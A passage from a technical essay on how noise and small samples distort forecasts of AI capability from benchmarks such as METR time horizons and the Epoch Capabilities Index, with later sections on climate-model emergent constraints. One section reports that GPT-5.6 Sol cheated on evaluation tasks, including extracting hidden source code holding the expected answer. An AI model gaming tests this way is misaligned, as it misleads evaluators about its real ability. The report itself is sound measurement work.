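| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

The spread of these differences implies an error variance of about 0.075 for a single measurement, roughly a third of what the intervals imply. With the spread of the five models above, $\lambda$ would be 0.92. Part of the difference is systematic for GPT-4o and o3, which did significantly better on the old software. On the enlarged suite, three models had almost the same horizons on both systems. These comparisons include luck within tasks and the effect of the software, but not the chance that a particular suite suits one model better than another. The reliability for general ability at software tasks is therefore probably between 0.765 and 0.92.

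### Noise in the human times

Each horizon is computed from a curve whose predictor, the time a person needs for each task, is also noisy. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true time. Where METR had no successful human attempt, a researcher estimated the time, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times.

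This noise flattens the success curve, as it would a straight line. The strongest models reach their 50% points at task lengths well above the middle of the data, so the flattening lengthens their horizons. An earlier mistake by METR had a similar effect. A penalty in the fitting procedure made all the curves slightly too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. The correction in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If it had lowered only Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, by the full 20%, $\lambda$ for the five models would be 0.71.

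To estimate the effect of noise in the human times, METR used simulation-extrapolation, which adds artificial noise and extends the trend back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is uncertain because adding as much noise as the data already contained increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. For frontier models in general, METR could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. The noise made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5.

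Across models, then, this noise produces an error that grows with capability and stretches the top of the scale. If the slope is positive, a forecaster who puts a new, strong model's horizon into a line fitted on weaker models would predict too high a response, whereas ordinary dilution would make the prediction too low.

Few published analyses allow for this source of error. A forum post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, uses a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, unlike METR's curve. But it treats the human times as known because its author didn't have the raw data, and the author accepts that this makes the intervals too narrow.

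### Few tasks near the frontier

The curve is also sensitive to results on tasks far from the horizon. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than the real ones. The estimate dropped because the curve is steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks.

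One check for contamination is to leave out the publicly available tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. For most models this changes the horizon by no more than 5 to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic, its developer, told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and the model seems strong at this type of task generally. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. That is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish whether the model did well because of leaked questions or real skill.

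Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. On the log scale, the estimate's error variance is about 0.86, four times the average for the five models above. If every model in an ensemble had errors that large, and the true spread stayed the same, $\lambda$ would be 0.44. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

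### Three horizons for one model

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

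| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart. The interval under the standard rule is three doublings wide and contains neither of the other estimates, because it includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts, but not from the choice of scoring rule. Running the model more often would narrow the interval but would not show which scoring rule to use.

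Counting every attempt in which a model cheats as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have solved the task properly. Counting them all as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding them removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR regards none of the three resulting numbers as robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model it tested was not far beyond its rivals.

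By May 2026, METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should help show where a strong model starts to fail. Tasks that need human judges add a different error, because another panel might score the same work differently.

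### Audits of the questions themselves

Two audits in 2026 found large errors that standard errors don't capture. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model's solution works. In February, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The Decoder covered the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September, the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

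The 59.4% rate of faulty tests does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. OpenAI found faulty tests in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. That 16-point loss would be much larger than the binomial standard error, which is 1.8 points at a score of 80%.

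Faulty tests alone might do little harm to a forecast. If they lowered every model's score by the same percentage, the fitted line would become proportionally steeper, and predictions for a new model scored on the same benchmark would not change. With contamination, the reduction is no longer the same for every model, because a model that has memorized the expected solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. This raises its score without making it a better agent on new problems.

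The other audit concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Corrections improve the benchmark, but old and new scores are different predictors, so a line fitted to the old scores needs refitting before anyone uses it with a new one. The corrected tier is also small. At a score of 50%, its 43 problems give a standard error of 7.6 points, so even with a perfect answer key it could distinguish only models whose scores are far apart.

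## Forecasts from small sets of AI models

Forecasters can reduce the noise in a single benchmark by combining several into one predictor, though some error remains.

### Principal components of benchmark scores

The method of Ruan and colleagues starts from the scores of 77 openly available models on eight benchmarks. The models belong to 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2. Ruan and colleagues assume that a short list of capabilities $S_m$ accounts for all the scores of model $m$ and also for its performance on the task of interest:

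$$B_{im}\approx\gamma_i^{\top}S_m,\qquad y_m\approx h\,g(\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha),\qquad g(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $B_{im}$ is the model's error rate on benchmark $i$, $y_m$ is its error rate on the task, and $g$ is the S-shaped curve. The factor $h$, which must lie between 0.8 and 1, allows for tasks that a weak model can pass by guessing.

Ruan and colleagues obtain $S_m$ by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third is mostly programming. They then fit $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $h$ by ordinary least squares.

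They count it as an advantage that the components come straight from the recorded scores, with no hidden quantities to estimate. But any noise in the scores then passes into the predictor. The components' variances limit how large that noise can be. If every benchmark had independent noise of the same size, the noise would add equally to the variance of all eight components. The last five together account for only 3% of the total variance, an average of 0.6% each, so noise can't contribute more than 0.6% of the total to any component. Reliability would then be at least 0.99 for the first component and at least 0.93 for the second and third, which average about 8.5% of the variance each.

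Dilution should therefore be slight in such a varied ensemble, unless the noise affects all of a model's scores together, which this check would miss. Any dilution would mainly affect the smaller components. Because the components are uncorrelated, noise multiplies each coefficient by the reliability of its own component, which makes specific skills look less important relative to general ability. Ruan and colleagues found that programming was especially important for agents.

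The number of models is a more serious limit on the agent forecasts. For most other tasks, the curve was fitted to 47 weaker models and tested on 30 stronger ones. For agents, only models with published agent scores could be used, and the top 10% were held out for testing. That left two test models on one collection of agent tasks and one on another, which implies totals of roughly 20 and 10. On the smaller collection, fitting three coefficients and an intercept to about nine models leaves about five degrees of freedom, and effectively fewer if some of the models belong to the same family.

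To save other researchers work, Ruan and colleagues also looked for small subsets of models that predict nearly as well as the full set. They added up the slope term of the prediction interval over all the models and picked the families that made the total smallest. The 12 models they picked gave much the same curves as all 47. This method favours models whose scores are far apart, which makes the slope more stable. It does not reduce dilution, because it selects on recorded scores, and leaving out models with middling scores doesn't change the average response among models with any given recorded score.

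### Noise under an S-shaped curve

Noise flattens an S-shaped curve more than it flattens a straight line. Models with the same recorded predictor have a range of true predictors, and averaging a steep curve over that range gives a shallower one. If the predictor and its noise are normal, the fitted slope inside $g$ is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda\beta_1}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\beta_1^2(1-\lambda)\sigma_x^2}}$$

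In the worked example, the true slope is 2 and the reliability is two thirds. The fitted slope is only 1.08, compared with 1.33 for a straight line. A model with a true predictor of 2 would pass 98% of tasks, but the fitted curve predicts 90% even when the predictor is measured exactly. Dividing the fitted slope by the reliability raises it only to 1.62.

The difference matters most for strong models. Near the ceiling, the curve predicts five times as many failures as the model would really have.

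### Models and benchmarks on one scale

Principal components require nearly every model to have taken every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this by giving each model a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=g\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

In the equation, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The equation comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues fitted it by least squares to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about seven per model. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both by assigning one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

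The fit has a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical score is about 10 percentage points off the curve. That is three times the error from question sampling on a 200-question test. Most of the misfit must therefore have other causes, such as models' special strengths and differences in how evaluators ran the tests.

Each error bar shows how much one model's capability had to change to raise the loss (the quantity that the fit minimises) by 5%. A long bar means that the data only weakly constrain that model's capability, but the bars have no stated probability of containing the true value.

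Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, now publishes a Bayesian version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the recorded scores follow a beta distribution around the same curve, and each benchmark has its own noise level $\sigma_b$, estimated together with the capabilities. The fit gives a 90% credible interval for each model.

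The equation also shows how precisely one score locates a model. Dividing the noise in the score by the steepness of the curve gives a standard error for $C_m$ of about

$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the expected score. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point. With noise of 10 percentage points, a score near 50% locates a model to within 1.9 ECI points, but a score near 95% only to within 4.4. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, does no better than 5 points. A forum post, *A benchmark is a sensor*, plots such curves for several public benchmarks. A model that is close to the ceiling on most of its tests will thus have a noisy index, and Epoch AI includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

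### How much combining benchmarks helps

Suppose that $k$ tests measure the same ability with independent errors of equal size. Averaging them divides the noise variance by $k$ and leaves the true variance alone, so the reliability of the average is

$$\lambda_k=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2/k}=\frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}$$

With $k=2$, this is the split-half formula from the previous section. A 200-question benchmark had a reliability of 0.46 among frontier models whose true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. Eight such benchmarks together have a reliability of 3.68/4.22 = 0.87.

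The gain is smaller if a model's errors on different tests are correlated. For example, a developer who trains a model heavily towards public benchmarks raises many of its scores at once. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's errors on two tests, the noise variance of the average is $\sigma_u^2[\rho+(1-\rho)/k]$, which cannot fall below $\rho\sigma_u^2$.

| Number of tests | Reliability, independent errors | Reliability, $\rho=0.1$ | Reliability, $\rho=0.3$ |
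|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Some errors of this kind get into the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their better results and may optimise for particular benchmarks. It reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. To look for optimisation, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that major developers report and from those they don't. The reported benchmarks gave values 0.12 units higher, nearly as much as the gap of 0.14 between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. But random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large (the p-values averaged 0.22), so the test neither establishes nor rules out an effect of optimisation.

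Ho and colleagues also provide some direct evidence that combining benchmarks helps. They predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon from their capability estimate and got an $R^2$ of 0.85. Eighteen single benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for the same test, and their median $R^2$ was 0.62. FrontierMath, one of the eighteen, reached 0.97, but with only about 10 models, so Ho and colleagues are right to be suspicious of that result.

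### Reliability of the Epoch index

Epoch AI publishes the index with a 90% interval for each model, so one can estimate $\lambda$ the same way as for METR's horizons. The standard error is the interval's width divided by 3.29.

| Models | Standard deviation of recorded index | Typical standard error | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five models from the METR calculation | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| The 12 models released in July 2026 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.92 |
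| The six OpenAI and Anthropic models released in June and July 2026 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.66 |

For the same five models, METR's horizon had a reliability of 0.765, so the index is the less noisy predictor. The index's reliability is still low among recent models from the two leading developers, because those models' scores are close together and have wide intervals.

These values are probably too low as estimates of dilution, since the models' errors are not independent. After each fit, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which leaves these two models with no interval. GPT-5 is one of the five models in the first row, so the standard error there is an average over the other four. Any error in the raw estimate for GPT-5 shifts the models around it by similar amounts and is included in their intervals, but a shared shift does not flatten the line.

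A forecaster also has to take every value from the same edition of the index. Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so new results can change the values of old models.

### Whether one score is enough

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure anything beyond general ability. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, and 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which were of this economic kind. (One model can appear in several configurations, with different settings for how long it reasons.)

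A single score, the first principal component, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. A standard rule for counting factors, which compares the data with random numbers, kept only that one. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

However, three factors did better than one when Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11. They reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is about 4% of the target's variance because Zhu had rescaled every benchmark to a variance of 1. The improvement also appeared for the other eight benchmarks and with any number of factors from two to five, but only in linear models. A single factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

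The results therefore give modest support for several factors. The linear models had the lowest errors, which is a reason to trust their results. But different settings of one model are not independent observations, so the interval may be too narrow. The other economic benchmarks also remained among the predictors, and Zhu notes that leaving them all out at once would have been a stricter test.

Skills that a single capability index doesn't capture mostly add to the scatter around the line, but they bias a forecast when the target model belongs to a group with a particular strength. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than expected from their overall capability on a programming benchmark and lower on one that involves identifying places from images. A forecast of the next Claude model's programming performance from a single index will therefore probably be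 too low.

Zhu also found that release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor ($R^2$ = 0.505). Two abilities that both improve with time will correlate across models even if neither depends on the other. The correlation may still support a forecast for next year's models, but only if developers keep improving both abilities together.

### What the forecast intervals include

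The effect of noise in an index depends on whether the index is the predictor or the outcome. In a trend over time, the index is the outcome and the predictor is the release date, which has no error, so the noise does not flatten the fitted line.

Selecting record-setting models biases the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, using models that set a record when they came out. Claude Fable 5, which set one in June 2026, scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro. Each score has a standard error of just under 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the chance that Fable 5 is truly the better model is about 61%. Among four equally capable models with standard errors of 1.8 points, the highest score would be 1.9 points too high on average, or about seven weeks of progress. This bias mostly raises the level of the trend and affects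 its slope only if the noise or the number of competitors changes.

The index becomes the predictor when a forecaster converts it into something else. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability was growing by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the trend from late 2025 to October 2028 and converted the result into a METR time horizon $h$, in minutes, with a line fitted across models:

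$$\ln h=3.69\,C-4.58$$

The reported horizon is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Adding three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year to GPT-5's capability of 2.65 reproduces the two ends of that interval, if a week is counted as 168 hours. The same calculation with the central rate of 0.55 gives about 8 weeks, so the source of the 17 is unclear. The interval therefore includes uncertainty in the growth rate but treats the conversion from capability to horizon as exact.

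The conversion is far from exact and relies on about 16 models. Ho and colleagues list no capability above 2.65, but the forecast is for about 4.3. If the 16 models are spread out like the 17 in their published list, an $R^2$ of 0.85 implies a scatter of about 0.58 in $\ln h$. The usual prediction interval for the conversion alone would then extend by a factor of about 10 in each direction. An interval that also included the uncertainty in the growth rate would span a factor of more than 100, instead of 11. Noise in $C$ also flattens the conversion line, which makes the predicted horizon too short.

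Noise can also make steady growth look like an acceleration. Ho and colleagues looked for a break after which capabilities grew at least twice as fast. When they tested this method on artificial data with steady growth, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method only as a prompt for further investigation.

### Seven models in common

Combining benchmarks doesn't help if too few models have data on both the predictor and the response. In an unreviewed preprint, Costa looked for public data on both for 62 selected systems. Estimates of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, existed for 43 of them and METR horizons for 26, but only seven had both.

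The gaps differ systematically between open and closed models. All 35 models with openly available weights had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. A line fitted to predict horizon from compute would therefore use only seven older closed models, but it would probably be applied to newer ones whose compute is unknown. Costa chose the sample, so these proportions may not hold for all models.

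Costa also examined what happens when evaluators revise a benchmark. METR had measured seven systems with both Time Horizon 1.0 and its successor, Time Horizon 1.1. Costa regressed the logarithms of the new horizons on those of the old ones and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, a tenfold increase on the old scale becomes a sixteenfold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of 120 days becomes 100 days for the same models.

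Seven systems are too few to establish whether the slope differs from 1. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. Costa calculates that the slope had to differ from 1 by about 25% for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread. Fewer would be enough if they were spread more widely.

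The scale used for scores can matter as much as the number of systems. For six models tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa got a slope of 1.31 with plain percentages but 0.98 after a transformation that straightens an S-shaped curve.

### Dilution between two versions of a test

Costa's regression treats the old horizons as exact, as the preprint acknowledges. Noise in them would flatten the slope, so the true slope could be above 1.206. But many of the tasks are in both versions, and a model that happens to find those tasks easy gets too long a horizon in both. The errors are then positively correlated, which raises the fitted slope. If both versions have the same error variance and the errors have correlation $c$, a true slope $b$ becomes

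$$\lambda b+c(1-\lambda)$$

Solving for $b$ gives the corrected slope. In the table, the reliability of METR's horizons is 0.97 with two versions of GPT-4 included and 0.765 without them. Costa's set of models may differ from both.

| Reliability of the old horizons | No shared error ($c=0$) | Half shared ($c=0.5$) | Fully shared ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| 0.90 | 1.34 | 1.28 | 1.23 |
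| 0.765 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.27 |

Dividing by the reliability ratio, which gives the "no shared error" column, would overcorrect. However, every value in the table is above 1.206, so this kind of noise does not explain the change of scale. The corrected slope would be below 1.206 only if the new horizons were noisier than the old ones by a fifth or more and the errors were almost perfectly correlated, which is unlikely because the new suite has more tasks. Costa would prefer Deming regression if both versions had comparable error estimates, but the standard formula also assumes independent errors. METR could estimate the correlation by resampling the shared tasks and calculating both horizons from each resample.

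### A hierarchical model for language models

Some methods do include an index's uncertainty in later estimates. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which scores models separately in mathematics and software engineering, draws benchmark difficulties and slopes from the posterior of the main index, typically 1,000 times. For each draw, it resamples the model's results in that field ten times and re-estimates the model's capability each time. The 10,000 estimates give a 90% interval that includes uncertainty about the benchmarks themselves.

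Treating a forecast the same way, by drawing each model's index from its interval, fitting a line, and repeating, makes the dilution worse. The published index already contains noise, and drawing from the interval adds the same amount again. In the worked example, the slope would fall from 1.33 to 1.00, as in the first step of simulation-extrapolation.

A hierarchical model avoids this by estimating the capabilities and the line together. For the Epoch index, it could be written as follows, with $t_m$ for the release date of model $m$ and $d(m)$ for its developer:

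$$\text{score}_{mb}\sim\text{Beta, with mean } g\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)\text{ and noise }\sigma_b$$

$$C_m\sim N(\mu_0+\mu_1t_m,\ \sigma_x^2)$$

$$y_m\mid C_m\sim N(\beta_0+\beta_1C_m+f_{d(m)},\ \sigma^2),\qquad f_d\sim N(0,\sigma_f^2)$$

Here $y_m$ is the response on an unbounded scale, such as the logarithm of a time horizon. The top line is Epoch AI's existing model. The second line corrects dilution. Epoch AI's version uses a flat prior instead, which would leave the fitted line uncorrected, as in Nijsse's simulations.

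Including the release date deals with a problem specific to AI. New models tend to be more capable than old ones, so a fixed mean would pull their estimated capabilities down towards those of outdated models. The developer terms $f_d$ allow for specialities such as Claude's programming skill and stop models from the same company counting as fully independent evidence. In case the target is a new kind of model that departs from the pattern, an analyst can multiply its $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma$ by a factor $\kappa$ greater than 1, as Sansom and colleagues do for the real climate.

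With very few models, correcting for noise in the predictor matters less than the uncertainty from the small sample. A least-squares line through the five models in the first row of the reliability table predicts that METR's horizon doubles for every 4.3 points on the index. Epoch AI estimated roughly 5 points when it launched the index. Dividing the slope by the reliability of 0.91 reduces the 4.3 points per doubling to 4.0. For a model with an index of 155, about the value for Claude Opus 4.6, this correction raises the predicted horizon from 9.1 to 10.4 hours (METR's own estimate was about 12). But the 95% prediction interval around the uncorrected line runs from 2.4 to 34 hours. With 25 models over the same range and with the same scatter, it would run from about 5 to 17 hours.

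## Held-out tests: do the intervals contain what happened?

The direct way to test whether prediction intervals are wide enough is to compare them with outcomes that weren't used in the fit. A single outcome inside its interval is weak evidence. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, lies inside the interval from the five-model line, but that interval is so wide that most plausible values would too. Estimating coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome, requires many outcomes, and they should come from cases that differ from the fitted models in the ways the real target might.

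### What each design can detect

The simplest held-out test in climate science leaves out one model. The tester fits the line to the other models, treats the missing model's predictor as if it were a real-world measurement, and checks whether the resulting interval contains that model's response. Repeating this for every model gives a coverage rate.

This design can't detect regression dilution, because every target comes from the same population as the ensemble and carries the same noise. It also can't detect a discrepancy between the models and the real climate. The samples are also small. If a method's 90% intervals contained the truth only 70% of the time, it would still have a 20% chance of missing no more than two of 13 models, which would look like good calibration.

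Fitting on one generation of climate models and testing on the next is a harder test, because newer models may fall outside the range of the older ones or represent a process differently. A relationship that arose by chance in CMIP5 will probably fail in CMIP6. But many CMIP6 models descend from CMIP5 models, so *Emergent constraints on the large scale atmospheric circulation and regional hydroclimate* (2021) treats CMIP6 as only a "partial" out-of-sample test. The test also cannot detect errors that both generations share, such as errors in the pattern of ocean warming that Armour and colleagues studied.

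AI forecasters can fit a relationship on earlier language models and use it to predict later ones. These later models are the systems people want to forecast, so dilution and discrepancy both affect the result. But there are few frontier models, and the forecast errors for them are correlated. If a new training method makes every new model better at programming, ten forecasts of programming scores will miss together and provide little more evidence than one.

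### Near-copies make leave-one-out look too good

Leaving out one model tests little if a closely related model stays in. In *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, Williamson and colleagues fitted a simple energy-balance model to each of 33 CMIP6 models. The response times were 13.4 and 13.3 years for two versions of HadGEM3 that differ in resolution, and 9.3 and 9.2 years for EC-Earth3 and its variant with interactive vegetation. The standard deviation across all 33 models was 2.6 years.

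In the earlier extreme case, the 24 entries are really 8 distinct models, each entered three times. When the tester removes one entry, its two copies remain at the same point and pull the line towards it. Assuming normal errors, the table compares the coverage that nominal 95% intervals would have in this test with their coverage for a new model at the same position.

| Distance from the ensemble mean | Coverage when one copy is left out | Coverage for a new model |
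|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 88% |
| 1 standard deviation | 97% | 87% |
| 2 standard deviations | 100% | 84% |

An interval of two standard deviations always contains the omitted entry, however large the scatter is. The test results therefore look best for extreme targets, even though the intervals are worst there. Leaving out all three copies at once would solve the problem. For real ensembles, the equivalent is to leave out a whole family of models. Testers then have to decide which models are related, but leaving out one model at a time already assumes that none are.

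### A blind test on European climate

O'Reilly, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing observational constraints on future European climate in an out-of-sample framework*, tested five methods of constraining projections from CMIP5-era models. They gave five research groups only the 1860–2014 data from 125 runs of the newer CMIP6 models, with the models' names removed. Each group treated each run's data as the real record and used them to predict how temperature and precipitation in three European regions would change between 1995–2014 and 2041–2060. O'Reilly and colleagues then compared the predictions with the withheld part of each run.

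Some of the methods give more weight to models that match the observed record, while others scale the simulated changes up or down to fit it. None of them fits a single line across models, but they use observations for the same purpose as an emergent constraint and depend in the same way on what the ensemble contains.

For summer temperature, the constraints generally made the central predictions more accurate, but the ranges were too narrow both with and without them. O'Reilly and colleagues measured this with the ratio of a prediction's spread to its typical error, which should be 1. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, a nominal 90% interval contains the outcome 81% of the time when the ratio is 0.8, and 68% of the time when it is 0.6. They also counted outcomes below the 1st percentile or above the 99th percentile of each prediction. About 2% should fall there, but for every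 method many more did, mostly at the warm end.

The warm misses came mainly from a difference between the two model generations. Of the 125 runs, 87 came from models with a higher ECS than any in CMIP5, and those runs accounted for most of the overconfidence. Weighting is especially vulnerable because it can't predict more warming than the warmest model in the ensemble. An ensemble prior similarly pulls a prediction back towards the models. The two methods that scale the warming did better at the warm extreme. However, most of the CMIP6 changes were within the CMIP5 range, so weighting could in principle have predicted them. The methods also failed to identify some strongly warming models from their historical records.

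O'Reilly and colleagues point out that leave-one-out testing could hardly have revealed substantial overconfidence. The theory of dilution supports this point, since coverage in the worked example fell once the targets' mean moved above the ensemble's. But that example keeps the true relationship fixed, and in the European test the relationship may also have changed. Without a separate estimate of the noise, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to dilution.

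Pooling the five predictions brought the share of outcomes beyond each extreme percentile down to about 1% in almost all cases. A pooled prediction is wider because its variance is the average variance of the methods plus the variance of their central estimates. If each method has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C and the central estimates have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the pooled standard deviation is 0.5 °C. Pooling is useful for reducing overconfidence, but the amount of widening depends on how much the methods disagree. In the Mediterranean, one poor method made the pooled range for summer temperature much too wide.

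For precipitation, the constraints brought no clear improvement in summer and often made the winter predictions worse. O'Reilly and colleagues attribute this partly to internal variability, which hides the weak climate signal, and partly to the methods, which neglect changes in atmospheric circulation. The first explanation only partly fits the theory of noisy measurements, because a method that allowed properly for the noise would have returned something close to the unconstrained projection. Some predictions got worse, which suggests that the methods gave the observational record too much weight.

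The test may be harder than predicting the real climate. When the groups used actual observations, the constraints changed the projections only modestly, because the real record is closer to the CMIP5 models than many of the CMIP6 runs are. The 125 runs are also not independent tests, since CMIP6 contains far fewer separate models.

### The temperature-variability constraint in CMIP6

*Emergent constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CMIP5* (Schlund, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) retested 11 published constraints on ECS with the newer CMIP6 models, and nearly all were weaker. One was Cox and colleagues' constraint, which uses the temperature-variability measure $\Psi$. Williamson and colleagues, who include the constraint's original proposers, found a correlation of 0.66 between $\Psi$ and ECS in 15 CMIP5 models but only 0.31 in 33 CMIP6 models.

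These correlations allow a rough check of the stated 66% interval, 2.8 ± 0.6 K, although they are not coverage rates. ECS in the CMIP6 models ranges from 1.84 to 5.68 K. A sample of 33 values from a normal distribution spans about 4.2 standard deviations on average, so the standard deviation is roughly 0.9 K. With a correlation of 0.31, the standard deviation about the regression line is 95% of that, or nearly 0.9 K. An interval of ±0.6 K would contain about half of the CMIP6 models with the observed value of $\Psi$, even if it were correctly centred for them.

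So the stated interval was too narrow for the next generation of models. We still don't know whether it contains the real ECS. The central estimate of 2.8 K looks reasonable next to the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which gave a best estimate of 3 K and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 K, but that assessment is a judgement from other evidence, not an observed outcome.

Williamson and colleagues traced the weaker relationship to the assumption that ECS is unrelated to $\sigma_Q$, the strength of the random heating that makes temperature fluctuate. In the theory behind the constraint, ECS is proportional to $\Psi/\sigma_Q$, so $\Psi$ can predict ECS by itself only if that assumption holds. The correlation between $\sigma_Q$ and ECS was −0.09 in CMIP5 but −0.58 in CMIP6. Sensitive CMIP6 models tend to have weaker random heating, so their temperatures fluctuate less than the original constraint predicts.

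Dividing $\Psi$ by $\sigma_Q$ brought back a strong relationship in both generations. Williamson and colleagues take this as support for the theory, though they say it can't yet constrain the real ECS because nobody knows how to observe $\sigma_Q$. The support is weaker than it looks. They did not measure $\sigma_Q$ independently but calculated it from the size of the temperature fluctuations $\sigma_T$, the heat loss per degree $k$ and the heat capacity $C$:

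$$\sigma_Q=\sigma_T\sqrt{2kC}$$

Substituting this into the new predictor gives

$$\frac{\Psi}{\sigma_Q}=\frac{\sigma_T/\sqrt{-\ln a}}{\sigma_T\sqrt{2kC}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2kC\,(-\ln a)}}$$

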